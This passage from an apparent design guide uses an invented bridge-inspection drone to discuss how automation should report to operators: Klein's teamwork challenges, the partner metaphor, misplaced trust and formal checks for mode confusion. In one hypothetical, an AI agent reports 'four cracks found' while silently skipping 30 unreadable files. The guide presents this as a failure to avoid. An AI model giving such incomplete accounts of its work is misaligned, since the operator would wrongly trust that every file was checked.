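### Ten challenges, applied to the drone

Klein and colleagues turned their account into six challenges for designers, and divided these into ten in a shorter article the same year. Two concern how the software models its partners and how it plans, and the other eight directly concern communication. Each of the eight appears below as a requirement on the drone, with invented values.

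| Challenge | Requirement on the drone |
|---|---|
| Enter into a Basic Compact | Before abandoning a task, it reports that it is stopping, why, and what it will do instead |
| Be predictable | It reports every change of route before making it, except to avoid a collision |
| Be directable | One command stops it in any mode, and the screen confirms the stop within one second |
| Reveal status and intentions | The screen always shows the current task, the next one and the motor power in reserve |
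| Interpret signals | If the operator stops it twice at the same girder, it offers to photograph that girder again |
| Negotiate goals | If the battery can't cover both remaining spans, it offers her the choice at least three minutes before it has to turn back |
| Help to manage attention | A failed memory card interrupts her, but a finished row of photographs does not |
| Control the costs of coordination | Routine progress reports need no reply, and she can answer any request with one press |

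These requirements conflict. A drone that learns from its operator's habits interprets her signals better but becomes harder to predict, and Klein and colleagues suggest that people may then be reluctant to adapt to it. Every acknowledgement also takes time. Klein and colleagues estimate that an email receipt takes each person five or ten seconds, which is trivial once but significant when repeated two hundred times in a flight.

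Designers can't add all of this at the end. The drone can offer a choice between two spans only if its planning software can compare two plans, and many planners take a set of goals and produce only one complete plan. In *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012) argue that designers should build in abilities for teamwork from the start, because these interact deeply with the software that makes a machine autonomous. They introduce an experiment in which students played a game of moving blocks with a software partner. Greater autonomy did not always improve the result, and it sometimes made the partner harder to understand and coordination worse. A student game is very different from flying a drone near a bridge in a crosswind, but the finding undermines the assumption that a more capable machine needs to report less.

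*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a method of the same name for this early work. The method starts from how the person and the robot depend on each other and derives requirements for observability, predictability and directability.

### How far a machine can keep the compact

Klein and colleagues did not think a machine could meet all these duties. They wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make. They thought some future agents might take part as a young child does, taking words literally and anticipating poorly. William Clancey, a researcher on work practice, went further and objected to calling such arrangements "teamwork".

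One of their examples was a navigation service that could find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on which landmarks the traveller knows. An AI agent can now ask the traveller about landmarks, but it can still lack context it needs. People's instructions often leave things out (*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, 2025), and an agent without the missing context can misread them and do the wrong thing.

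A specification should therefore list acts that the machine can perform, such as reading back a command or reporting that it has stopped, and leave the rest of the understanding to the operator and her training. It should not require the machine to "maintain common ground", because nobody could test that. The designer should also treat Klein and colleagues' list as a well-argued proposal, because they drew it from incidents and analogies and did not compare operators with and without such a machine.

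Recent work on AI agents has taken up the general argument. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* argues that developers should build agents that work with people before pursuing fully autonomous ones. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey, also holds that full autonomy may not suit many real uses, partly because agents get stuck on long tasks and can take unintended, harmful actions. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do people's work, cites the article on the ten challenges. A developer who keeps a person involved still has to work out what the agent owes that person.

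These duties apply fairly directly to AI agents. Suppose the operator gives an agent the drone's 212 photographs and asks it to list every crack. Before starting, the agent should tell her what it will count as a crack, since the request doesn't define one. If 30 of the files won't open, it should tell her during the work, while she can still send the drone back. If it instead examines the other 182 and reports "inspection finished: four cracks found", it has abandoned part of the task without telling her. The final report should read "182 of 212 photographs examined, four cracks found, 30 files unreadable", followed by the names of the girders in those 30 files.

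## Whether to treat the system as a conversational partner

Many of the duties in the previous section come from comparing machines with human partners, such as drivers in a convoy. A designer could take the comparison literally and build a machine that talks with its operator by voice or in a chat window. She could also drop the comparison and fulfill the same duties with a panel of gauges.

The argument for a partner goes like this:

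1. An operator and a machine whose actions depend on each other need a shared understanding of the situation.
2. People maintain such an understanding through conversation, in which they tell, ask, acknowledge and correct.
3. A machine that takes over part of the work should also do its part in maintaining that understanding.
4. Designers should therefore build the machine to report, ask and answer as a conversational partner would.

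Several researchers have supported this view. Norman wanted car designers to think of the driver and the automation as a team of "collaborative partners". Klein and colleagues rejected the advice that good automation should be barely noticeable, because they thought people need to picture the machine as an agent that takes part in the work. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming*, a 2025 review, held that the view of technology as a tool needs updating now that AI agents exist.

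The argument's second step describes how people maintain a shared understanding, but it doesn't show that a machine has to do it the same way. Klein and colleagues were aware of this gap. They didn't want to copy people for the sake of it, which they likened to insisting that aircraft flap their wings. They also warned that conversation is a poor model for work that follows a fixed plan or needs exact timing. For example, a relay runner says only "stick", and the runner ahead puts a hand back for the baton, because training has made anything longer unnecessary.

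### Whether a machine can mean anything

Grice used his maxims to explain how hearers work out what a speaker intends. If the drone's software intends nothing, there seems to be no intention for its operator to work out.

In *Roles for Agent Assistants in Field Science* (2004), Clancey argues more broadly that words such as "intelligence", "knowledge" and "collaboration" refer to qualities that only people have shown, and that applying them to software confuses the aims of AI research with its results. He came across a database built to assist scientists that listed "Robotic Agent" and "Person" as the two entries under "All Persons".

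An operator can infer the purpose of a system's message because somebody chose when it would appear. Suppose a drone's designer set the wind limit to appear whenever the wind passes 10 metres per second. An operator who sees it and concludes that the wind is close to the limit has correctly worked out the designer's purpose, much as a driver does with a road sign. If the designer had instead set the same line to appear every ten minutes as a reminder, her conclusion would be wrong. Operators therefore need to learn what triggers each message, an explanation they don't need for a colleague's remark.

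This answer is weaker for an AI agent. No designer chose its sentences, so there may be no human purpose behind a report that mentions four cracks and leaves out 30 unreadable files. The operator will probably still assume that the agent looked at everything. Whether or not a language model has intentions of its own, the agent's designer has to find out how often operators draw true conclusions from its reports. She can do this by asking operators what they concluded and comparing their answers with the log.

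### What the machine cannot detect

People in conversation also rely on their surroundings, which they can usually all see and hear. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman showed how little of this may be available to a machine. At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, she filmed people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system could register only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button. It could not detect their talk or puzzled looks, and it interpreted the actions it did register according to a plan its designers expected users to follow. If a mistake matched a proper step in some other procedure, the system carried on with that procedure, and the users could take its response as a sign that they were doing well.

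The navigation service that couldn't find the "least confusing" route had the same problem. In a simulator study that Klein and colleagues describe, the operators had the trouble instead. The pilots had entered altitude limits for their approach, and then air traffic control moved them to another runway. A human colleague would have kept the limits, because the change of runway didn't affect them. The software deleted them, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or never understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not correct the descent before the aircraft broke a limit.

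Treating the system as a partner can mislead operators about what to expect from it. Klein and colleagues point out that people often predict their teammates' behaviour by asking what they would do themselves, and that this usually doesn't work with machines. Operators who think of the software as a colleague are also more likely to assume that it remembers what a colleague would.

Partners can, however, do useful work together while sharing very little. Clancey studied about an hour and a half of conversation from the Apollo 17 mission between two astronauts on the Moon, Gene Cernan and Jack Schmitt, and Bob Parker in Houston. Parker recorded the numbers on sample bags, kept track of the time, gave directions and remembered where things were, but did none of the physical work. When Cernan needed new bags, he asked Parker, although Schmitt was nearby and also knew the answer. Clancey thought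 software could easily take over many of these services.

A machine with such a narrow job needs only a clock, a map and a list of bags as its shared situation. But Parker was an astronaut himself and could use what he knew whenever a request went beyond the list. Software can't be expected to do that reliably.

So the drone's designer should list what the machine cannot detect as well as what it can, and give the operator a way to supply any missing information that matters. If she sees a maintenance crew climbing the south pier, she needs a command for "people on south pier". An AI agent can accept this in ordinary words, but somebody still has to realise that it lacks the information.

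### "Teammate", "collaborator" and "tool"

Some critics accept that machines should inform people but object to the words "team" and "collaboration". Clancey bases his objection on a second set of recordings, of a biologist and a geologist gathering rocks in the Canadian Arctic. At one point they found a rock they both wanted. The biologist was looking forward to cracking it open to look for organisms inside, but the geologist said he wouldn't mind having it himself, and the biologist gave way.

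For Clancey, collaboration requires this kind of negotiation between people who each have their own project and recognise the other's. A machine has no project, so it can assist people but cannot collaborate with them. His standard also excludes most human assistants, and even drivers in a convoy, who in his view are only coordinating their driving.

Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, raise a more practical worry. Collaboration suggests that the parties have a similar status. A machine may have considerable freedom in how it does a task, but people always choose its purpose, and those people may not be the ones who work beside it. Most workers' AI "co-workers" will probably belong to their employer. Suppose the drone's operator wants a second look at a doubtful girder, but her company has set the drone to finish by noon. If she thinks of the drone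 as her partner, she may not notice that it is keeping to the company's deadline.

The word "team" has also become too loose to be much use in research. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, examined 53 papers with experiments on human-AI teams and found five types of team. In one study, a person and an AI system used facial recognition to decide who could enter a building. In another, two people and an AI system carried out a photographic reconnaissance flight. According to *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), which draws on their review, nearly half of this literature is about an "assistant" that acts only after the user starts the interaction. A designer who reads that some practice "improves human-AI teams" should check which arrangement the researchers tested before applying the result to a drone.

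Supporters of the word defend it as a guide for designers. Klein and colleagues sympathised with Clancey's point but kept the terms because they thought ideas about teamwork might help developers avoid unpleasant surprises. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* also uses the term without implying that the software is a person. Using the word this way is reasonable as long as only designers hear it, but operators may hear it too.

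*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) suggests that presenting a computer as a partner can change how people respond to it. In the experiment, 56 people worked with a computer. The researchers told some of them that they and the computer depended on each other, and also gave some a shared identity with it. People who believed in the dependence thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, and went along with it more. A shared identity alone had no such effect.

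This result comes from a single laboratory study in 1996. If it holds for operators, removing "teammate" from the manual won't protect them much, because the risk comes more from the working arrangement than from the name. The drone's operator does depend on the drone, and learning this might make her more open to its influence, whatever the manual calls it.

Clifford Nass later became a critic himself. He and Victoria Groom concluded that "Simply put, robots fail as teammates," a line Ben Shneiderman quotes in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2021 book on human-centred AI. Groom and Nass thought that calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect it to fill a human role, and that people react badly when it can't.

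Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, prefers the term "tele-bot" for a device that people control from a distance. He applies it to drones, even those that can hover and fly home automatically. He doesn't object to users calling their computers teammates, but he worries that designers will copy human abilities and neglect the things computers do better.

### Speech compared with a good display

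Computers can show many values at once, while speech delivers them one after another. Clancey's Apollo transcripts show how slow this can be. When Parker asked the crew to open an instrument and let it cool, Schmitt wanted to know whether that meant turning it off, and settling the question took several remarks and about 14 seconds. At another point, Cernan read out a nine-digit gravity measurement twice. Clancey notes that a wireless link would now send such readings automatically. Cernan also kept forgetting to report the readings on the lunar rover because they all looked fine to him. A person who reads out the instruments is likely to omit whatever seems normal, which leaves listeners with no trend to follow.

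Shneiderman describes a team that programmed a rescue robot to send its operators written descriptions of its video images. The operators would have learned more, and sooner, from the video itself. He favours screens full of well-organised information, such as the Bloomberg terminal, where financial traders keep many windows in fixed places so that they know where to look. In *Human Centered AI* (2021), he presents such displays as a way for people to stay in charge of technology while asking better questions of it.

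Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed for process plants around 1990, takes this further. Its displays show the physical limits of a process so that operators can see how close they are to one without calculating it. The drone's screen could show a circle for the available thrust and an arrow for the push of the wind. As the wind picks up, the arrow grows towards the edge of the circle. The operator can see the state, the trend and the limit at a glance, without a written message.

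The engineer Peter Ladkin doubts that linguistic ideas are always the right way to study how people use computers. In *Verbal Communication Protocols in Safety-Critical System Operations* (2012), he points out that someone at a desktop computer interacts with it only through the narrow channels of keyboard and screen. He applies linguistic analysis to explicit communication that affects safety, but finds that even there the solutions are often mainly technical.

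His main example is a collision over southern Germany in July 2002. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zürich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. At almost the same moment, the aircraft's collision-avoidance devices advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both crews descended. The controller had also given the wrong direction for the Boeing, which led the Tupolev's commander to believe a third aircraft was nearby.

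Ladkin lists the information available to the controller, each of the two crews and each of the two devices, and all five lists differ. He concludes that the parties' representations of the situation must be compatible, and that any party that needs a particular fact must have access to its true value. The controller, for example, learned far too late that the devices had issued advice, which a data link could have sent him automatically.

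Ladkin's requirements cover much of what Klein and colleagues mean by common ground, but they don't mention conversation. A designer can therefore reject the partner metaphor and still have definite requirements to test.

Displays have weaknesses too. Nobody knows whether the operator has looked at them, as with the control wheel in Norman's fuel-leak case, and they show only the quantities their designers thought to include. An operator who wants to know why the drone skipped a girder needs to ask and get an answer, and one who is studying a crack may hear a spoken warning but miss a line of text.

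The evidence supports using displays for quantities that change continuously, and words for events, reasons and choices. Speech makes most sense when the operator's eyes are busy. The slowness of speech is not an argument against conversation in general, because people can also converse in writing.

### Human-like manner and misplaced trust

A friendly voice might make operators trust a machine more than its performance deserves. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. One can change without the other, and recent evidence that a human-like manner affects trust is stronger than the evidence that it affects reliance.

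*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) studied people working with a conversational agent and found that they often treated it like a human partner. Even participants who thought of it mainly as a tool described a sense of collaboration. The study attributes part of the increase in trust it observed to these feelings and warns that they encourage misplaced trust. But the evidence for these feelings comes from participants' comments, which can't show whether anyone accepted more wrong answers as a result.

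In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants gave or refused approval, talked to an AI system and then decided again. The researchers varied how warm the system was and how closely it tailored its replies to the user's context. In every version, between 38 and 44 per cent of participants switched from approval to rejection. Warmth therefore made little visible difference to their decisions, although the AI system seems to have influenced many of them.

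Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance, and the relationship was modest (coefficient 0.21, p = 0.04). People who knew more about AI relied on the system slightly more, so training alone may not make operators sceptical. However, the experiment involved only a single decision, and an operator who works with the same voice for months could respond differently.

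Other experiments suggest that a well-presented answer can mislead people even when it isn't friendly. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answer was wrong. In another study, people answering medical questions with access to AI checked facts less and performed worse. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* adds that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support. Removing the drone's first name and cheerful tone would not prevent these effects, because people were responding to signs that an answer was well founded.

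A designer can meet this objection and still write useful messages, because a report can be cooperative without sounding human. The same inspection could produce "Good news, girder 7 looks great!" or "Girder 7, north face: no crack detected, 3 of 12 photographs blurred." Only the second message mentions the blurred photographs, which would make an operator look again.

Plain wording can also be unsafe. *The Decision to Verify* notes that relying too little on a system can do as much harm as relying too much. The designer should therefore try both wordings in the simulator, include some wrong reports among the right ones, and count how often operators accept each kind of report.

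### Responsibility

The last objection is that talk of partners makes it harder to say who is responsible. Shneiderman insists that computers are never responsible, legally or morally. He approves of the US Air Force's decision to call its vehicles "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned", which made it clear that a pilot is in charge. He also cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that human-like robots can lead people to expect them to take responsibility. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review that covers Shneiderman's work, contrasts the ambiguous responsibility of "teammates" with the clearer lines of control of "supertools".

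The wording of a single message can obscure who made a decision. If a drone's log reads "We decided to skip girder 7", nobody can tell afterwards whether the operator agreed. "Girder 7 skipped automatically at 10:42, gusts above limit, operator has not approved" makes it clear that the drone acted without the operator's approval.

Calling the machine a tool doesn't settle who should do what. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* argues that the combined result can be wrong even when the human and the AI agent each act correctly. It recommends judging the collaboration as a whole, starting with whether each can monitor what the other does.

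The 2002 collision fits this description. Ladkin considers the Tupolev commander's decision rational, given that he believed there were two other aircraft. Procedures allowed the controller to keep giving information during the manoeuvre. A different name for the avoidance device would not have helped the crew decide what to do about a third aircraft that didn't exist.

Extra information can also bring new responsibilities. Ladkin reports that controllers had legitimate worries about receiving the devices' advice automatically, because it wasn't clear what they would have to do in response. A specification should therefore identify who must act on each message and what that person may leave to the machine.

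### A fuel gauge and an AI agent

In Norman's fuel-leak case, the crew got their first clue from the falling gauge for tank 3. A fuel gauge has no intentions and takes no part in conversation, so a machine can evidently contribute to a shared understanding without conversing. The argument for treating the system as a conversational partner therefore fails as a general rule.

The gauge's designer still has duties to the operator even if she rejects the metaphor. A needle stuck at half full gives false information just as a false sentence does. In the fuel-leak case, the needle could have gone on falling unseen if the second officer had been busy with something else. A gauge is enough when somebody looks at it often and knows what the reading means. Otherwise the designer should add a message that interrupts the operator, for example when the fuel is falling faster than the engines can burn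 it.

With an AI agent, the designer has much less choice. The operator types a request in ordinary language and the agent replies in sentences, so they are having a conversation whether or not the designer calls it one. Calling the agent a tool won't stop the operator from reading "four cracks found" as a report on all 212 photographs. It also may not change how she feels about the agent, judging by the participants in *From Fixed to Flexible* who thought of theirs as a tool.

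The designer can still choose what to display around the conversation. Ordinary software can count the files that the agent has opened and show "182 of 212 examined" beside the chat window. Like a fuel gauge, this count stays on the screen whatever the model writes, and the operator can use it to check the model's statements.

### The design choice behind each objection

Critics of the partner metaphor often object to different things, which two works from 2026 help to separate. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* distinguishes the human-like features designers build into a machine from the human qualities users attribute to it. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* also separates cues such as language and role from physical appearance. Designers control the features and cues directly but can only influence how users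 interpret them, so the table below sorts the objections by what designers can change.

Of the six objections, only the one about the shared situation changes the duties themselves, limiting them to facts that the machine can detect or the operator can supply. A drone that stops saving photographs should still report it, whichever objection one accepts.

| Objection | What it counts against | Design choice for the drone |
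|---|---|---|
| A machine may have no intentions | The label "partner" | Give every fixed message a definite trigger and teach it to operators |
| The machine lacks the shared situation | Duties that depend on facts it cannot detect | List those facts and let the operator enter the ones that matter |
| "Team" and "collaboration" are the wrong words | The label | Call it a remotely piloted drone and show who set its goals and deadlines |
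| Speech is slow and sequential | The spoken medium | Show power, wind and battery continuously, and keep speech for warnings when the operator's eyes are busy |
| Human-like speech may raise trust too far | The human-like manner | Leave out the first name and the cheerful tone, and test the wording with planted errors |
| Responsibility becomes unclear | The label and the human-like manner | Avoid "we", record who approved each decision, and name the person who must act on each message |

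## Specifying reports of state and mode

A designer has to decide what the operator needs to know before choosing between a gauge, a line of text and a spoken warning. For state and mode, she can do much of this on paper by listing the operator's decisions, then the system's internal states, and then working out which states the operator must be able to tell apart.

### From decisions to states

The designer starts with the operator's decisions because a complex machine has far more internal states than a screen can usefully show. For each decision, the designer writes down the information it requires and how late that information can arrive. The tolerable delay is the time left before harm occurs, minus the time the operator needs to read the report, decide and act. If the drone will pass behind a pier in ten seconds and the operator needs six seconds to read the screen and stop it, a report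 that affects this decision can arrive at most four seconds late.

All the entries below are invented.

| Decision | Information she needs | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to fly behind a pier, where the radio link may fail | What the drone will do if the link fails | 4 seconds |
| Whether to back away from a girder | Motor power, its recent trend and its maximum | 1 second |
| Whether to believe the wind reading | Whether the sensor is working | 3 seconds |
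| Whether to photograph a row again | Which photographs the drone has saved | Until it leaves the span |

The designer should list the system's internal states from the software, because an existing screen may hide some of them. The list should include every change the system can make by itself and any stored setting that affects what it does next.

Any guesses the system makes about its operator belong on the list too. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes a software assistant for US Army helicopter crews that infers which task each pilot is working on. Lighted buttons show its current guesses, and a pilot can press one to correct it. Pilots who used the US Air Force's version could not change its assessment of the situation or ask what that assessment was based on. If they disagreed, they could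 only ignore its suggestions.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about which mode a system is in or what the system will do in that mode. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, use a related term, "lack of mode awareness", for a lack of knowledge and understanding of the automation's current and future status and behaviour. Including the future matters because an operator can read the name of a mode correctly and still be surprised by what the system does next.

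In their study, a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, then one of the most advanced automated airliners, a change of runway silently deleted the altitude limits that pilots had entered. According to Klein and colleagues' figures, most of the pilots noticed the deletion, but too late to stay within the limits. A display that only let these pilots discover the deletion eventually would therefore not have helped them.

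Sarter and Woods treat lack of mode awareness as a symptom of poor coordination between people and machines, not simply as the pilot's problem. They found that the A320 seemed to create more opportunities for pilots to step in late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. They suggest that the cause may be the system's greater autonomy and the tighter links between its parts. One such link causes a runway change to erase altitude limits as well.

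Late runway changes also cause trouble in real flights. A report in NASA's incident reporting system, ASRS, describes a crew that missed an altitude restriction after a late runway change at Orlando International Airport. The pilot who set the lower altitude believed the aircraft was already south of the point where the restriction applied. The incident shows that a crew can lose track of the aircraft's position during such a change, but it isn't evidence that software deleted anything.

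### Checking a display against the machine

A designer can find some of these traps without a simulator, by formally checking whether the display and manual give the operator enough information to predict what the machine will do. Michael Heymann and Asaf Degani describe such a check in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*.

Their main example is a vehicle's gearbox with three speeds (low, medium and high), which the driver changes by pushing a lever up or down. Within each speed, the gearbox also shifts automatically between torque settings. Low has three settings, medium has two and high has three, which makes eight internal states. The driver needs to know which speed the gearbox is in and which one it will enter next, but she doesn't need to follow the torque settings for their own sake.

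If the display shows only LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH, the driver can't predict what will happen when she pushes the lever up from low. This selects medium from the first two torque settings but high from the third, and the display shows LOW for all three.

A more careful designer might split the label into LOW-1, from which the lever leads to medium, and LOW-2, from which it leads to high. The label changes when the gearbox shifts automatically. This looks like a repair, and the check shows whether it is one:

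1. **Model the machine.** Write down every internal state and every event that moves the machine from one state to another, including the automatic ones.
2. **State the task.** Sort the states into the groups that the operator must be able to tell apart, here the three speeds.
3. **Model the user.** Write down, in the same form, what somebody who relies on the display and the manual would believe after each event.
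4. **Run the two together.** Start both models at the same point and apply the same events. An event that the display doesn't reveal moves the machine but leaves the user's belief where it was.
5. **Search every combination they can reach.** In an error state, the user believes that the machine is in one group when it is in another. In a blocking state, the machine can make a displayed change that the user's model doesn't include.

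The gearbox starts in its first low setting, and the display shows LOW-1. It shifts automatically into the second low setting, and the display changes to LOW-2. The driver then pushes the lever up, expecting high, but from the second setting this still shifts the gearbox to medium. The check therefore reaches an error state after only two events.

### Finding the smallest adequate display

A designer who keeps inventing labels and checking them might never find a display that works, or might settle for one larger than necessary. Heymann and Degani therefore start with every internal state and merge those that the operator doesn't need to distinguish.

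Two states can share a label if they belong to the same group and no sequence of events leads from them to different groups. To find such pairs, the designer makes a table of all possible pairs (28 for eight states) and crosses out those whose members belong to different groups. She then crosses out any pair that a single event would turn into a pair already crossed out, and repeats this step until no more pairs can be crossed out.

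In the gearbox, one push of the lever takes the second low setting to medium and the third to high, so those two settings cannot be grouped. The first and third cannot be grouped for the same reason. The lever takes both the first and second to medium, but an automatic shift moves them to the second and third, which cannot be grouped, so the first and second cannot be grouped either. The two medium settings stay grouped, as do the three high ones.

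The smallest adequate display therefore has five labels, three of them for the low speed, although the driver cares about only three speeds. In a more abstract example, Heymann and Degani reduce a machine with nine states and 25 transitions to one with five states and 16 transitions.

The same reasoning applies to events. The display can leave out an event that never changes the label, and it can report several events as one if they always have the same effect. Sometimes the procedure yields more than one smallest display, and the designer chooses between them on other grounds.

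### The drone's two kinds of HOLD

Suppose the drone normally holds its position by satellite. Under the bridge deck it sometimes loses the signal and holds its position by camera instead. If the radio link to the van then fails, the drone can't find its way home, so it lands where it is, and over a river it would be lost. The table lists the drone's flight states, which are invented.

| Internal state | Label on the screen | If the radio link fails |
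|---|---|---|
| Satellite hold, camera idle | HOLD | Flies home |
| Satellite hold, saving photographs | HOLD | Flies home |
| Camera hold | HOLD | Lands where it is |
| Flying home | RETURN | Keeps flying home |
| Landing | LANDING | Keeps landing |

The operator has to know whether the drone is holding, flying home or landing, and which of these it will do next. Her manual states that a drone in HOLD flies home if the link fails. Running the two models together gives this sequence:

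| Event | What the drone does | What the operator believes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Holds by satellite | It is holding |
| Satellite signal fails, screen unchanged | Holds by camera | It is holding |
| Radio link fails | Lands | It is flying home |

The display fails at the last step, when the drone can no longer send a correction. The operator watches the sky above the van while the drone comes down in the river. If the manual explained that HOLD may end in either outcome, it would correct her false belief, but she still couldn't predict which one would happen.

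The designer can fix the display by splitting the label into "HOLD: flies home if link fails" and "HOLD: LANDS HERE if link fails". The label now changes when the drone loses the satellite signal, so the operator is no longer wrong about what the drone will do if the link fails. She can bring it out from under the deck before doing anything that might break the link.

Changing the machine would also work. If the drone landed in both cases, a single HOLD label would be enough, but then every lost link over the river would mean losing a drone. Heymann and Degani treat the machine as fixed, so their method doesn't cover such changes. A designer who can still change the software should consider them.

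The two satellite holds can share a label, because every event that matters to the flight affects them in the same way. That leaves four labels for five states. But this display is adequate only for decisions about the flight, because it hides whether the drone is saving photographs. A failed memory card would be invisible again. Once the designer adds the decision about whether to rephotograph a row, the operator must be able to tell saving from not saving. The designer has to repeat the merging whenever a decision is added to the list.

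The check does not test wording either, so "HOLD 1" and "HOLD 2" would pass, although the operator would have to remember which is which. The 2003 edition of the FAA's human factors design standard recommends that people be able to recognise the purpose of seldom-used modes immediately, and gives the example of labelling an engine failure function "ENG OUT".

Operators also have to notice a new label. Mosier and colleagues report a study of a simulated remote-controlled robot in which control sometimes shifted between the operator and the automation. Operators were more aware of the situation when both a sound and a visual cue marked the shift than when there was only one cue or none. The drone's designer might therefore add a short tone when the drone changes from satellite to camera hold.

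The altitude-limit study shows why passing the check is not enough. If the manual had explained what it meant when the two indications disappeared, the formal user model would have tracked the change correctly and the display could have passed. But that model represents a user who never looks away or forgets the manual. The check can therefore prove that a display leaves out necessary information, but only a test with people can show whether they use the information it contains.

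### Effort and trend

The gearbox has separate settings, but a drone's motor power varies continuously. Heymann and Degani left continuous systems to future research, along with systems in which timing matters. A designer can still apply their reasoning to a continuous quantity by dividing it into bands.

A status report should use different labels for a system that is holding steady with control to spare and one that is holding steady at or near its limit. A drone holding steady at 45 per cent power and another at 95 per cent show the same camera picture, but a strong gust leaves the first in place and pushes the second into a nearby girder. The 747's autopilot could likewise have plenty of wheel movement left or none, and its status in both cases was "engaged".

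An effort report should therefore give the present effort and the maximum together, since 70 per cent means little to an operator who doesn't know what happens at 100. In wind it should also give the recent peak, because the drone may average 70 per cent over a minute but reach 92 per cent in each gust, leaving little in reserve.

A trend report also shows how fast the effort is growing. The drone's power has risen from 45 to 70 per cent in five minutes, or five points a minute. At that rate it will reach its maximum in six minutes. The screen could show this as a countdown, but such an estimate can be far off. After the 747's engine failed, its control wheel took roughly half a minute to reach its limit, although a countdown started at 20 degrees would have given about seven seconds because the wheel was turning so fast.

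In that case the error would have been on the safe side, but a wind that strengthens suddenly produces the opposite error. A plot of the last five minutes of power against the maximum is better, since it lets the operator see whether the line is bending. The FAA also recommends a graphic format for changing data that users must monitor.

When a system fixes a problem instead of compensating for it, its report should include the correction. In a simulation that Mosier and colleagues describe, an assistant for fighter pilots detected that fuel wasn't transferring properly. It traced the fault to a stuck valve, toggled the valve and told the pilot what it had done. The pilot had authorised this kind of repair before the mission. The crew with the real fuel leak, by contrast, had only a turned control wheel to go by.

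### Sensor and system health

Each reading needs a report on the health of the sensor that produced it. Because the drone's wind sensor can jam, a reading of "4 metres per second" can mean either that the air is calm or that the sensor is broken. An operator deciding whether to stay near a girder must be able to tell which.

The FAA standard distinguishes faulty input from faulty processing. Its example is a system that uses two kinds of radar to warn controllers of conflicts between aircraft. A bad warning could come from either radar or from the calculation that combines them, and the user should be able to find out which. If the drone reports a gust that the operator can't see in the picture, she should likewise be able to find out whether the sensor or the software is at fault. She has reason to ignore the reading if a sensor is blocked, but to land if the flight software is faulty.

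An operator who is told which part has failed may still not know what to do. In September 2007, as an American Airlines MD-82 was climbing out of St Louis, a light correctly showed that a valve in an engine's starter was open, but not what that could lead to. According to Mosier and colleagues, the pilots weren't sure how to interpret the light and didn't consult the relevant checklist. When the fire alarm sounded a few moments later, the first officer seemed surprised, because he hadn't expected a stuck valve to cause an engine fire.

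Many correct fault reports can also leave operators with a poor understanding of the system's overall state. In November 2010 an engine broke apart on a Qantas Airbus A380 shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. For more than 90 minutes the crew worked through alerts about hydraulics, electrics, brakes, fuel and flight controls. The display often showed instructions for actions they had already carried out, while a fuel leak left the aircraft increasingly out of balance.

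The crew later told investigators that they had eventually set the list aside and asked what was still working. Mosier and colleagues write that the crew could develop a workable plan for the landing only after they did this. This is one crew's account of one flight, but the reasoning is sound. A pilot lands with the systems that remain, and a computer could have saved the crew the effort of identifying them from a long list of failures.

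A health report should state which part failed, when it failed, which functions no longer work and which still do. For a drone, the report might read, "Wind sensor blocked since 10:42. Gust warnings off. Hover and return unaffected." After several failures, the screen should replace the separate messages with one list of what the drone can still do.

### Comparison with the FAA standard

The drone's display now covers state, mode, effort and health, so the designer can check it against the FAA's 2003 rules. In such standards, "shall" normally marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

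| The standard asks for | Wording | The drone's display |
|---|---|---|
| Clear identification of modes and functions | should | Two HOLD labels, each with the result of a lost link |
| As few modes as possible | should | Keeps both kinds of hold, because removing one would lose drones |
| Status and trend information, as needed | shall | Five-minute plot of motor power, with peak and maximum |
| Failures that are unmistakable and identify the component | shall | "Wind sensor blocked since 10:42", with the effects |
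| A sign that automation is still monitoring after a long quiet period | should | Missing |

The last row shows a gap that the formal check would have missed. During a calm hover nothing on the screen changes, and a failed gust warning looks the same as a working one that has detected no gusts. The designer could show the time of the last completed self-check.

The formal check is stricter than the standard about modes, however. A tester applying the standard might well have accepted the original HOLD label as clear identification, since it was large, legible and true. Another rule in the standard is more relevant to the fault, because it calls for an alert about the implications of interactions between modes, especially hazardous ones, but the standard doesn't explain how to find those interactions. The formal check provides a way to find them, so a specification can take its list of topics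 from the standard and use the check to test modes.

### Large systems and learned ones

The check has to search every combination of states that the machine and the user's model can reach. The drone has five flight states, but a system with 30 independent on-off settings has more than a billion states. The table for merging them would need about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> pairs. Ronen Erez wrote software to do the merging for Heymann and Degani, but no computer can fill in a table that large.

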